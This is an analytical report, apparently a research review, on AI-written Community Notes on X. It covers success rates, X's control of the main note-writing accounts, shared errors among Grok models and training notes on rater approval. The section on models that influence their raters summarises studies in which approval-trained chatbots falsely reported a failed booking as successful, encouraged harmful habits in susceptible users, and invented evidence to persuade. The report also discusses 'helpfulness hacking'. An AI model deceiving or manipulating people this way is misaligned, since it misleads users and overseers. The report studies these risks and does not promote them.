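*AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), from the think tank R Street Institute, is a much larger study and reports a much larger advantage for AI notes. It analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 written by 24 AI accounts. Of the AI notes, 18.0% were rated helpful, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes with enough ratings to reach a verdict, the figures were 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes.

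R Street introduced this second measure to separate the quality of notes from the shortage of raters. But it counts only notes that reach a verdict, which leaves out about 80% of the AI notes and 87% of the human notes, and whether a note reaches a verdict depends partly on its quality. A note that raters find dull or unnecessary but not bad enough to reject drops out of the calculation, while one they clearly reject counts as a failure. A cautious writer can therefore score well without getting more notes displayed.

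Li and Bakker's figures make it possible to test this because their AI and human notes concerned the same posts. Their AI program had 211 helpful notes and 18 not helpful ones, a success rate of 92% among notes with a verdict. The human writers had 240 and 55, or 81%. By R Street's measure, the AI did much better, even though a larger share of the human notes reached the public. Among notes written within an hour of each other, the rates were 91% and 79%, while almost equal shares were displayed. Counting only notes with a verdict can thus produce a 12-point gap between groups that are about equally likely to get a note displayed.

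The simpler comparison, 18.0% for AI programs against 8.9% for people, avoids that bias but has others. AI programs choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post. Also, 17.6% of the human notes were confirming notes, which X never displays. Without them, the human rate would be about 10.9%.

R Street also calculated that AI notes used 304 ratings for every helpful note, while human notes used 908. In Li and Bakker's trial, the figures were about 455 and 610. That trial involved only one AI program, but it suggests that much of the threefold difference comes from which posts the writers choose.

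The bias matters most for R Street's main recommendation, to direct raters towards writers with high success rates. R Street estimates that 7,040 AI notes had too few ratings for a verdict and that 6,193 of them would be found helpful if they got enough ratings. This assumes that neglected notes would do as well as notes that already have a verdict. Among Li and Bakker's AI notes with at least 50 ratings, only 29.4% were found helpful, a rate that would yield about 2,070. R Street had already removed notes that divided raters along political lines, so the true number could exceed 2,070, but 6,193 still looks far too high.

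Both studies found that AI notes are more often unnecessary than human notes. R Street found that raters chose "note not needed" as a reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes, compared with 42.4% on human notes. In one example, an AI program correctly noted that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there. R Street estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours rating AI notes that they considered unnecessary.

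In Li and Bakker's trial, raters praised AI notes more often than human notes for good sources and neutral language. But when they criticised a note, they called it "incorrect" at similar rates for AI notes (24.0%) and human notes (22.6%). The AI notes' advantage therefore seems to come more from presentation and sourcing than from fewer perceived errors.

### From eight accounts to one operator

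In less than a year, AI accounts came to write more than half of the visible notes. In November 2025, CJR counted eight AI accounts that together wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (2025), from the news site Indicator, reported that one of them, which wrote the Boston note, already had 174 helpful notes, compared with 105 for the most successful human. Indicator's *Grok, is this true* (2026) put the AI share at about 11% in December and 18% in January. In the first three weeks of May 2026, Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes.

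At that point, Indicator believed that "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers" held the power. X's publications showed that this was wrong in the autumn, when Miller and colleagues described the Community Writer and the company released its code. DiResta reported in October that X ran the six dominant accounts. In September, those accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all helpful notes, including those written by humans.

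Concentration of note writing at X differs from concentration among hobbyists. Twitter created the programme so that users, rather than the company, would judge what was misleading. X now proposes most of the corrections its users see, and its owner posts about politics and has had notes attached to his own posts. There is no evidence that X has slanted the Community Writer, and outsiders can inspect its published code and prompts. But one change to a prompt or a model could now affect more than half of all displayed notes.

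Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer must pass the same test, obey the same quota and use the same public interface as everyone else. But DiResta points out that X can use Grok and search its own posts for free, while outsiders have to pay. X also bars others from training or fine-tuning a foundation model on its content, which seems to rule out an outside equivalent of CN Grok trained on posts.

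DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that many local government websites block automated visitors, and that election officials often respond to rumours on Facebook or X, where the bot can't necessarily read their answers. The bot then has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere. When a rumour is moving fast, X's programs can search the original posts while an unpaid competitor waits for that coverage.

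### When one family of models answers, writes and filters

Versions of Grok produce the public replies, draft the Community Writer's notes and predict whether raters will approve the drafts. Grok's reply and a note in the burglary thread may therefore not be two separate checks, as a reader might assume. Even Li and Bakker's independent program used Grok for its research. Related models can make the same mistake without copying each other, because they may have learned the same false claim in training or drawn on the same unreliable page.

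Shared errors also weaken the filters. Suppose one draft in ten is false, and a filter stops 80% of the false drafts and passes 80% of the true ones. If the filter's errors are unrelated to the writer's, only 2.7% of the notes that pass are false. If the filter instead repeats the writer's error on half of the false drafts and passes all of those, while still stopping 80% of the other false drafts, the share rises to 7.7%. The Community Writer runs some filters five times on the same draft, which reduces random errors but not errors that the model makes every time.

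Nobody has published a count of how often Grok's replies and the Community Writer's notes are wrong in the same way, so the size of this problem on X is unknown. The two models have different training and instructions, and both search for current evidence, which should remove some shared errors. But even notes written by people are not entirely independent of Grok. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of the human notes linked to Grok's account or pages. Users who request a note can also suggest posts on X as sources, including Grok's public replies.

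X responds to such concerns by saying that people make the final decision. The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025) quotes X's launch slogan for the programs, "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge." Keith Coleman told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on display shows how much people value them. X also marks AI notes in purple on the rating form, so raters can see which ones they are.

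Raters can veto AI notes, but they can't approve a draft that a filter has discarded. On 42% of the posts with a helpful note in June, no human had proposed an alternative. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that volunteers saw the AI note and were satisfied with it, but some may never have seen the post.

The veto also works better against some errors than others. CJR found one AI note from 2025 that placed an incident in September of that year "after Trump's presidency ended", and another that called Trump a private citizen. Raters kept both off the site, presumably because most people know who the president is. Few raters would know how many burglaries a particular city had last year, and one who asked Grok to check that figure could get the same wrong answer from a version of the model that wrote the note.

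## Training and revising notes on the crowd's approval

Raters can veto an AI note, but their votes also influence what AI programs write next. Developers can train a model on past votes, or have it revise a draft while people are still rating it. Either method should make notes more acceptable to raters, but it makes them more accurate only to the extent that raters prefer accurate notes.

### Predicted approval as a reward

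In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Chatbot developers often base the reward on a small group of paid people who compare pairs of answers. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed using the ratings of a whole community instead, and called the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. Three of the nine authors worked on X's Community Notes team. The method has three steps:

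1. A reward model learns from past ratings to predict how various types of raters would vote on a draft.
2. The program combines these predicted votes into an expected helpfulness score, which estimates how well the draft would do under the bridging algorithm.
3. The note-writing model receives that expected score as its reward.

Predicting each viewpoint separately matters when one side does most of the voting. Suppose 80% of the people who rate notes on the burglary post support the mayor. A partisan draft would win over 90% of supporters and 20% of opponents, while another draft would win over 70% of each group. In a simple count, the partisan draft gets 76% approval and the other gets 70%. Under the simplified scoring formula from the earlier example, with an overall mean of 0.30 and no penalty on large values, the partisan draft scores 0.25 and the other scores 0.40, just enough to be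 displayed.

This reward discourages notes that please only one side, but it doesn't discourage a confident tone or an impressive list of links if both sides like those things whether or not the note is right. Li and colleagues call this risk "helpfulness hacking" and warn that a capable model could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. They expect that a model trained only to maximise the predicted score would write in a bland, inoffensive style, so they suggest rewarding novelty as well. They also worry that AI could overload raters and discourage human writers.

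The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. The Community Writer now uses several components trained on past notes and verdicts, and other researchers have adopted the method's name. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations to train a model to predict which of two items a scientific community will receive better. This signal doesn't require agreement between people who usually disagree. Like a helpful vote, a citation records how people received a piece of work, and they may have received it well even though it was wrong.

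### Approval can rise faster than accuracy

A program can favour style over accuracy without any training, simply by writing several drafts and submitting the one it expects raters to like best. Suppose drafts vary in accuracy and style, and that raters respond as follows:

$$\text{rating} = \text{accuracy} + 2 \times \text{style} + 2 \times \text{chance}$$

The weights are invented. The three parts are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, so the rating has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+4+4} = 3$. Its correlation is 1/3 with accuracy and 2/3 with style. The best-rated of ten drafts is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean rating. Multiplying 1.54 by the correlations gives an expected gain of 0.51 in accuracy and 1.03 in style.

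Accuracy still improves here, at half the rate of style. But the two may conflict, since a note on X is limited to 280 characters and a necessary caveat can take the place of a more striking sentence. The right half of the table uses an assumed correlation of −0.8 between accuracy and style.

| Drafts to choose from | Accuracy, if unrelated to style | Style | Accuracy, if in conflict with style | Style |
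|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.28 | +0.56 | −0.21 | +0.42 |
| 10 | +0.51 | +1.03 | −0.38 | +0.77 |
| 100 | +0.84 | +1.67 | −0.62 | +1.25 |

Ratings rise with the number of drafts in both cases, so a platform that tracks only approval can't tell whether its notes are becoming more or less accurate.

Adding raters doesn't solve this. It averages out chance variation in ratings but not a preference for style that most raters share, so selection becomes more precise even when it favors the wrong quality. Without chance variation, choosing among ten drafts raises accuracy by 0.69 if accuracy and style are unrelated, but lowers it by 0.69 if they conflict.

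### Approved notes that misuse their sources

In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied how closely approval follows accuracy on X, using CrowdNotes+, their system for writing and evaluating health notes with language models. They took 634 health notes that raters had found not helpful and whose links all still worked, and added a random sample of 634 helpful ones. The language model GPT-4.1 then judged whether each note's sources were relevant and, if so, whether the note represented them correctly.

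| Result of the check | Helpful notes | Not helpful notes |
|---|---|---|
| Sources relevant | 89.3% | 71.5% |
| Sources relevant and represented correctly | 75.2% | 44.3% |

Helpful notes passed far more often, so the crowd's approval is informative. But about a quarter of the helpful notes failed, 68 because they cited irrelevant sources and 89 because they misrepresented relevant ones. Two experts reviewed those 89 and found misreadings, overgeneralisations and claims that the sources didn't support.

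A note can fail this test even if its correction is true. One helpful note concerned a post claiming that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. The note linked to an association page about the risks of heart disease, which did not mention COVID-19 vaccines. This helps reconcile the result with the study described earlier, in which medical experts judged 97% of sampled vaccine notes entirely accurate. Those experts assessed the notes' accuracy, while Wu and colleagues assessed whether the cited evidence supported them.

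Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often reward fluency over factual rigour. This fits their data, but they did not measure fluency or show raters the same facts in better and worse prose. Raters may instead have approved a poorly sourced note because they already knew the post was false.

They also trained HealthJudge, a small language model, on 2,713 notes with known verdicts. It predicted the crowd's verdict on 1,000 other notes with 81.4% accuracy, averaged over the two verdicts. It saw the posts and the text of the notes, but none of the links. A reward model of this kind could predict approval fairly well without rewarding a note-writing model for reading its sources properly.

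Better writing can also come with better use of evidence. When GPT-4.1 wrote new notes from the links in the 634 helpful notes, 87.9% of its notes represented relevant sources correctly, compared with 75.2% of the human notes. The figure for Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, was 56.9%. GPT-4.1 judged its own notes, which may have inflated its score, but the reasoning model o3 scored 87.7%.

### Claims that take effort to check

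Reading a note takes seconds, while checking its sources can take much longer. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, tested whether this difference affects which notes succeed. They collected 2,250 posts about COVID-19 vaccines from January 2024 to June 2025, each with a proposed note calling it misleading. In a survey, 382 US residents rated from 1 to 5 how difficult the claims would be to check. Two people assessed each post without seeing its notes.

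In the easiest category, 9.3% of posts had a helpful note, compared with 5.0% in the hardest. Volunteers proposed about as many notes on hard claims as on easy ones, but fewer people rated the notes on hard ones. Each extra point of difficulty was associated with 6.5 fewer ratings on the post's leading note. "Helpful" ratings fell by 5.1 and "not helpful" ratings by 1.3, though the second drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Difficulty thus seems to reduce the number of raters more than it increases disagreement among them.

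The gap was widest for claims that people were likely to believe. Only 4.6% of the posts that were plausible and hard to check had a helpful note, compared with 10.5% of the easiest to check.

Wack and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check all the posts with web access, and it did not judge the harder ones significantly more likely to be true, so greater accuracy probably doesn't explain why raters held back on them. Weaker notes may explain part of the gap, since notes on harder claims had fewer links and raters more often marked them as missing key points. The survey participants were not Community Notes raters, and two people who assessed the same post barely agreed on its difficulty. Such noise would normally make the relationship look weaker than it is.

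The authors interpret the pattern as aversion to effort. But a conscientious rater who can't assess a note might also leave it unrated, which is better than approving it unread. The fall in helpful votes on hard claims suggests that raters don't simply approve whatever sounds right, which tempers Wu and colleagues' conclusion.

The missing votes distort the training data for a model that learns from verdicts. If volunteers proposed notes on equal numbers of the easiest and hardest posts, 65% of the posts with a helpful note would come from the easiest group. A reward model would learn less about hard claims, and a program that maximises approval would do best by avoiding them.

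### Retraining on what the crowd selects

Once AI notes make up much of the data, a developer may train each new model on those outputs of the previous one that people preferred. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this leads. In their theory, people see $K$ outputs and pick one, with a higher chance for outputs that they value more. The next model learns to imitate the picks. If $K$ is very large, the probability of an output $x$ changes from one round to the next like this:

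$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Here $r(x)$ is how much people value the output, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. After $t$ rounds, the output's probability is its original probability times a factor proportional to $e^{t\,r(x)}$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would produce the same result if its usual penalty for departing from the original model had weight $1/t$. Imitating selected outputs therefore trains a model to please people even if the developer never defines a reward.

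Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward rises to the highest level available from the first model, while the variance of the reward falls to zero. Each round's progress depends on variety among the outputs, which selection removes.

Suppose half of a model's notes are plain and half are polished, and that people who compare one of each choose the polished note 60% of the time. If the developer trains each round on the winners of random pairs of the model's notes, the polished share rises to 55% after one round, 74% after five and 89% after ten, and plain notes eventually disappear. If half of the training data instead comes from a fixed collection of human notes, evenly split between the two styles, the polished share settles at 55%.

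Ferbach and colleagues observed both patterns with image generators. When they selected for images that a classifier recognised as airplanes, the model produced almost nothing but airplanes within ten rounds. When they selected for the classifier's confidence, whatever the subject, the mix of subjects still became increasingly uneven. Mixing in real images kept the subjects roughly balanced. Selecting notes for approval could likewise narrow their subjects or sources without any rater wanting that.

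#### When preferences drift too

These results assume that people's preferences stay the same. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let preferences shift slightly towards the model's average output after every round. When the model trains only on selected outputs, any output with a large enough head start takes over, and preferences come to match it. In one experiment, simulated users who initially preferred airplanes drove the share of airplane images from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. Users who initially preferred cats pushed the same model towards cats.

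Outside data can prevent this lock-in. With 90% real images in each round, both runs stayed close to an even mix. Xiukun Wei and colleagues prove that enough outside data leads to one final state regardless of the starting point. The proof applies only if selected outputs make up less than one sixth of the training data, even when users barely distinguish between outputs, and the limit falls as users become choosier. Staying below the limit is sufficient but not necessary. In another experiment, carefully chosen real images preserved four vulnerable categories for 20 rounds even though selected outputs made up 67% of the data.

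Outside data is a weaker defence against sabotage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports experiments in which an attacker targeted 20% of the preference comparisons. In those experiments, adding a limited amount of real data did not keep the model aligned with what users wanted.

On X, notes by volunteers could serve as outside data, but AI already writes about half of the notes on display. Some volunteers also use Grok for research, so there are fewer independent notes than human-written ones. Unlike images, each note must fit a particular post and can cite evidence from outside the model, so an AI writer can't collapse into producing one note for everything. Its range of tones, sources and claims could still narrow, though experiments with images can't show how quickly.

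### Models that learn to influence their raters

Selection changes what a model writes, but raters still apply their own judgement. Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for changing that judgement, which is a form of steering. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models.

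In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, some users approved when the chatbot encouraged harmful habits. Even if only 2% of users responded this way, it learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Using another AI to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some cases and led to subtler manipulation in others.

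This kind of targeting would be difficult with Community Notes. Every rater reads the same text, so a program can't flatter one person in private, and its notes need approval from raters with opposing views. The booking case is more relevant because the deception worked on users who couldn't check what the chatbot had done. Raters can open a note's links, but those who don't are in much the same position as those users.

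*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a note writer's situation by giving the model a fixed set of evidence. The study used 1,221 games based on historical trials at London's Old Bailey. A small language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade another model, the juror, to convict. Its reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction. The researchers also used the juror's model as a judge to compare the prosecutor's claims with the evidence.

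Against a juror who started at 10%, training increased the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for one prosecutor model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another. Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Training also made the models worse at recognising their own inventions, since later versions accepted more of the same false claims as true. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts, but the reward didn't distinguish them from invention.

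The prosecutor also used false information more often after training against a more resistant juror. It did so in nearly all games when the juror started at 10%, compared with 73% when the juror started at 50%. A model trained to pass the bridging algorithm would face a similar pressure to win over reluctant readers. However, a note writer also has to satisfy people who can look up its sources, and it gets only one turn to persuade each rater.

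A large and varied crowd offers less protection than one might expect. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a model that was trained to persuade one other model and also became more persuasive to two models it had not trained against. If human raters also share weaknesses, variety among them won't cancel these out. The crowd that decides on a particular note may also be small. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reran X's published algorithm with different pools of raters and found that a note's display often depended on a few dozen very active people.

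These training experiments show that rewarding approval can produce deception without anyone asking for it. All the targets of persuasion were language models, so the experiments can't show how often human raters would catch the deception. In Li and Bakker's field trial, raters called AI notes written without such training "incorrect" about as often as human notes, which suggests that those AI notes are not unusually inaccurate. The trial doesn't show what further training on approval would do.

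### Collaborative Notes revise within days

Training affects notes only when a new model comes into use. With Collaborative Notes, feedback can change a note's text while people are still rating it, which makes this the fastest measured loop between the crowd and an AI on X. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyses every Collaborative Note up to 5 May 2026. In three months, the system produced 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts and collected 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

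A volunteer needs a strong record of helpful notes to request a draft from Grok. Automatic checks reject drafts that look like spam or seem inaccurate. Once a draft passes, Grok readily replaces a version that raters have found not helpful, but revises a helpful one only for a strong reason. A note's status locks after two weeks without any changes.

#### Which suggestions Grok adopts

About 10,500 pieces of feedback were written suggestions. De and colleagues sorted them with GPT-5.5 and used another model to judge whether the next version adopted them.

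| Purpose of the suggestion | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|
| Dispute a claim in the note | 40.1% |
| Comment on the rules or on whether the post needs a note | 21.4% |
| Add context | 15.7% |
| Criticise a source | 7.3% |
| Express a personal or moral opinion | 6.7% |
| Object to AI writing notes | 4.8% |
| Change wording or format | 4.1% |

Grok adopted 37.7% of the criticisms of sources and 31.3% of the suggested changes to wording or format, but only 1.2% of the personal opinions and 4% of the objections to AI. Almost half of all suggestions contained nothing verifiable. Grok thus filters the crowd's suggestions and mostly adopts specific ones.

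Some of the suggestions associated with higher scores did not improve the evidence. Across 285 revisions that adopted at least one suggestion, disputing a claim was associated with a rise of 0.085 in the helpfulness score, and changing the wording or format with a rise of 0.081. A note needs a score of about 0.40 to be displayed. Criticizing sources and adding context had no statistically significant association with the score, and it made no difference whether a suggestion contained verifiable details. These are correlations in a small sample, but they fit the concern that raters can reward presentation as much as substance.

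#### Gains with setbacks

On average, both the last version of a note and its best version scored significantly higher than the first. Notes with seven or more versions gained more than those with two or three. But few notes improved with every revision, and many scores rose and fell several times.

Part of the measured gain probably comes from luck. If five versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best one's expected score would still be 1.16 standard deviations above the average. The last version is a fairer comparison, but luck also inflates its score, though by less. Grok keeps replacing rejected versions and tends to leave approved ones alone, so a series of revisions is more likely to end on a lucky score than an unlucky one.

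The raters also change from version to version. Of the people who rated the first version, 40.9% rated the second and 21.7% rated the fifth. The scoring formula accounts for differences in raters' leniency and viewpoint, but each version still has to get most of its votes from new people.

#### Why so few reach the public

| Type of note | Reached helpful status | Median number of raters |
|---|---|---|
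| Collaborative | 1.8% | 5 |
| Other AI notes | 14.1% | 12 |
| Human | 9.0% | 23 |

Counting versions separately could make Collaborative Notes look worse than they are. But even if 1.8% of all 19,146 versions were rated helpful and each was on a different post, only about 3.3% of the posts would have had a helpful version. Collaborative Notes did worse than the other types of note on every topic that De and colleagues examined, and those that received a verdict took longer to get it.

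The shortage of ratings is a large part of the explanation. The median note had five raters, counting everyone who rated any version. That is just enough for the system to calculate a score and about half of what a note effectively needs to be displayed. These raters are also unusually active and polarised. They had cast 936 ratings on average, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes, and 83.3% had earned the right to write notes themselves. Suggestions from people with more extreme viewpoints were associated with smaller improvements.

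Collaborative Notes can be useful despite their low success rate, because they often cover posts that other writers miss. On 76.5% of the posts that had one, nobody had proposed any other kind of note. When a Collaborative Note was rated helpful, it was the only helpful note in 65.9% of cases. De and colleagues leave open whether these posts were harder to check. If they were, reluctance to take on difficult claims could be another reason so few raters voted.

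## How AI answers can influence the raters

Grok's answers can influence how raters vote on a Collaborative Note, and those votes change what Grok writes. The risk is greatest when an answer moves raters of opposing viewpoints in the same direction, because the bridging algorithm offers little protection against that.

### A shift that both sides share

Suppose 50 of the mayor's supporters and 50 opponents rate a note on the burglary post, and 36 supporters and 26 opponents rate it helpful. Under the simplified scoring formula, with an overall mean of 0.30, the note scores 0.32 and misses the threshold of 0.40. Now suppose half of the raters on each side first read an answer from Grok that supports the note, which raises their chance of rating it helpful by 0.2. Five more people on each side then rate the note helpful, and it is displayed with a score of 0.42.

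| Whose votes the answer changes | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Note factor | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 36 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Half of each side, upwards | 41 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Half of the supporters, upwards | 41 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Half of the supporters upwards, half of the opponents downwards | 41 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

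The example ignores the penalty on large values, which would change these scores by less than 0.001. The score here is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus the overall mean, and the note factor is half the difference between the two rates. If both rates rise by the same amount, the factor stays the same and the note's score rises by that amount. If only one side's rate changes, half of the change goes into the score and half into the factor. The change goes entirely into the factor only when the two rates move by equal amounts in opposite directions.

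Different reactions from the two sides are therefore not enough. If the answer moved its readers by 0.3 on one side and 0.1 on the other, the note would still reach 0.42. The size of each side also matters. With 80 supporters and 20 opponents, raising the score by 0.10 would take 16 changed votes among the supporters but only four among the opponents.

When the answer moves both sides alike, the rise in the score is simply

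$$\text{share of raters who read the answer} \times \text{average effect on those readers}$$

With an effect of 0.2, a note at 0.38 reaches the 0.40 needed for display if 10% of its raters have read the answer, while a note at 0.32 reaches it if 40% have. An answer that wrongly defends a post can likewise lower a sound note's score enough to keep it off the site.

A shared influence can also make individual votes more accurate while making agreement between opposing sides weaker evidence that a verdict is correct. Suppose that raters working alone misjudge one note in five and that an AI misjudges one in ten. Two independent raters from opposite sides agree on 68% of notes, and they are wrong about 5.9% of those. If both copy the AI, each votes more accurately than before, but they agree on every note and are wrong about 10% of them.

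### Early verdicts and later votes

Experiments on other websites and in laboratories show that one visible opinion can easily affect the next. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave a random first vote to some of about 100,000 comments on a news site where users voted on each other's comments. A fake vote in favour made the next reader 32% more likely to vote in favour and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. Fake votes against a comment had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them.

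X makes this copying harder by delaying the release of its voting data, but Grok's answer is public within minutes. If raters responded to it as the site's users responded to votes, an answer that supported a note would have more effect than one that opposed it. But unlike a vote, an answer gives reasons, and a rater who follows good reasons is not merely copying.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students to estimate facts, such as Swiss crime figures, several times in a row. When the students could see each other's estimates, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) also describes how estimates can bunch around a biased value, which the group takes as agreement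 even if the value is far from the truth.

Social influence doesn't always have this effect. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people to try to explain why earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions. Whether influence helped depended on how centralised it was and on how people's first estimates were distributed, so the same arrangement can improve answers to one question and worsen answers to another. An answer bot is a highly centralised influence, since one source may reach every rater. Its effect on accuracy could therefore vary a good deal from topic to topic.

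### How raters respond when a note goes on display

Displaying a note is Community Notes' own public signal of approval. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) studied how raters react to this signal. They compared the votes on each displayed note in the four hours before and the four hours after display. Their data run from November 2022 to July 2024, before Grok arrived in threads.

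Display immediately increased the number of votes by 39.3%. To see who changed their behaviour, the researchers grouped raters by how often they had agreed with the note's author. The table shows the immediate change in net helpful votes ("helpful" minus "not helpful") per 15 minutes.

| Raters | All displayed notes | Notes that later disappeared | Notes that stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually agree with the author | +0.148 | +0.298 | +0.087 |
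| In between | +0.139 | +0.287 | +0.070 |
| Usually disagree with the author | −0.032 | −0.083 | −0.011 |

Of the 43,782 notes that X displayed, 30.2% later lost their helpful status. After display, these notes attracted a larger surplus of favourable votes than the notes that stayed up. But the favourable votes came from the note author's usual allies and from raters in between, while opponents became more negative, so much of the gain could not count towards the score. When the researchers reran X's algorithm without the opponents' votes, scores rose most for the notes that had lost their status.

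Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear more because of polarised voting than because of poor quality. In support, they found that opponents also turned against notes that cited reliable websites. But they did not check whether the notes that disappeared were accurate, and removing a group of mostly critical votes will usually raise a score. The study is stronger evidence that raters react to a public verdict, and that their reaction depends on which side it favours.

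### Bias that people pick up from an AI

An AI may influence people more than another person would. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, people judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy, and their judgements were slightly biased towards sad. An AI trained on these judgements exaggerated the bias, and new participants who worked with the AI became more biased themselves.

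The effect was significantly larger than in similar chains of people. Glickman and Sharot say this is because AI systems tend to amplify the biases in their data and people treat an AI's judgement differently from a person's. Participants often didn't realise how much the AI had affected them. If the same holds for raters, asking them whether Grok influenced their vote would underestimate its influence.

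These tasks were very different from fact-checking, though, because participants could not look up how sad a set of faces was, whereas a rater can open a note's links. The experiments are most relevant to raters who vote on an impression, or to notes about framing and context, which raters cannot judge from the sources alone.

Over a longer period, the same sort of loop might entrench beliefs. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority and then learn the strengthened versions. In their simulations, this process reduced the diversity of beliefs and could entrench false ones. They also found sudden, lasting drops in diversity in records of how people used GPT models after new versions came out. The simulations show that lock-in is possible, but the drops are only consistent with it, because other changes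 in the product or its users could have caused them.

### Which way Grok's answers move people

Whether Grok's influence passes through the bridging algorithm depends on how people on each side react to its answers. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It analyzes more than 1.5 million fact-check requests that users made to Grok and Perplexity's bot on X between February and September 2025. It also reports an experiment in which 1,592 people in the United States saw AI fact-checks. These made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies.

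Participants' responses to a fact-check depended on their party when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. On X, Grok's name is attached to every answer it gives in a thread, so some of its influence should end up in the note factor. How much depends on whether one party moved away from Grok's verdict or moved towards it less than the other party did, and the published summary doesn't specify which.

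An AI without a partisan reputation could therefore be the greater danger to a bridging algorithm, because raters on both sides may follow it. The thread doesn't show when a rater has checked a note with Perplexity or with a chatbot outside X. But raters who use different chatbots keep some of their independence, because the chatbots don't always give the same answer. Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that, on posts both bots had assessed, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating 52.6% of the time and opposite ratings, one true and one false, 13.6% of the time.

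The harm a shared influence can do also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the February 2026 version of the study, the Grok bot agreed with human fact-checkers on 54.5% of ratings for a sample of 100 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 64.0%. A later version, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts and found almost no gap between the two rates. In the February study, versions of Grok that developers can use directly agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot did, and almost as often as fact-checkers agreed with each other. The answers raters were most likely to see were therefore not the best the model could give.

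*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports an experiment in which people became less likely to believe true headlines after an AI wrongly labelled them false. On X, this kind of error would help an inaccurate note, because a rater who thinks an accurate post is false has a reason to approve a note that says so.

Actual votes on X fit the idea that raters are swayed by Grok, but they fit equally well with the idea that raters and Grok both recognise which posts are accurate. In the sample that Wack and Warren collected in early 2026, notes that called a post misleading received 54.7% "helpful" votes if Grok had judged the post false, and 47.8% if Grok had judged it true. Among posts with at least one such note, X displayed one on 27.5% of those Grok had judged false and on 15.5% of those it had judged true.

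Separating the two explanations would require checking whether raters who had read Grok's answer repeated its error on the posts it got wrong. Raters don't always defer to Grok. In the same sample, they approved almost 100 notes that disputed the central claims of posts Grok had called true.

### How many raters see an answer

Grok usually answers early enough to affect the vote. For just over half of the posts that received a note in Wack and Warren's data, users had asked Grok about the post before anyone wrote the note. The median note came half an hour after the first question, so many raters could have read Grok's answer before they voted.

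The best evidence that few raters read AI answers is Bobek and colleagues' finding that the median Grok reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. If only 1% of a note's raters had read an answer that raised their ratings by 0.2, the note's score would rise by 0.002, which would matter only for a note almost exactly at the threshold.

The finding that the number of questions did not predict note requests or helpful notes is based on 69,157 posts, of which 3,381 had a note and 635 had a helpful one. The analysis controlled for the posts' popularity, subject and author. When the number of questions rose by one standard deviation, the odds of a helpful note changed by less than 1%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. However, in two supplementary analyses, more questions were associated with slightly higher odds that someone wrote a note, by 4% and 6%.

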